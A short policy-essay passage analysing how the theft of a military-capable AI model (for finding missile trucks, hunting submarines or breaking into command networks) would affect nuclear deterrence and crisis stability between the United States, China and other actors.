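The danger from a stolen model also depends on the forces the thief already has. If China stole a model that could find missile trucks, it could use the model to hide its own trucks better, but the United States has no missile trucks to find. The theft would probably make both sides' deterrents more secure. A stolen model that could break into command networks would threaten the United States too. So would one that improved submarine hunting, though China has far less chance of finding American submarines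 in the open ocean.

A stolen copy could also spread further than the first thief intended. A second government or a criminal group might steal it, or an insider might publish it. Most of these owners wouldn't have satellites or accurate missiles, but some could attack a command network and leave a nuclear state unsure who had done it. Allies could gain such capabilities too. The Modern War Institute asks what would happen on the Korean peninsula if South Korea, which already plans to destroy North Korean weapons with conventional missiles, got much better tools for finding them.

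A secret theft gives the thief time to repair its forces, but it doesn't deter anyone. A leader who doesn't know about the theft may attack, believing the rival is still exposed. The thief could reveal the theft, but then the leader would hurry to protect its own networks and might have a reason to strike before the thief finished its repairs. The leader can reduce both dangers by repairing its own command system first. A thief would then have less to attack, and the leader would have less reason to fear waiting.
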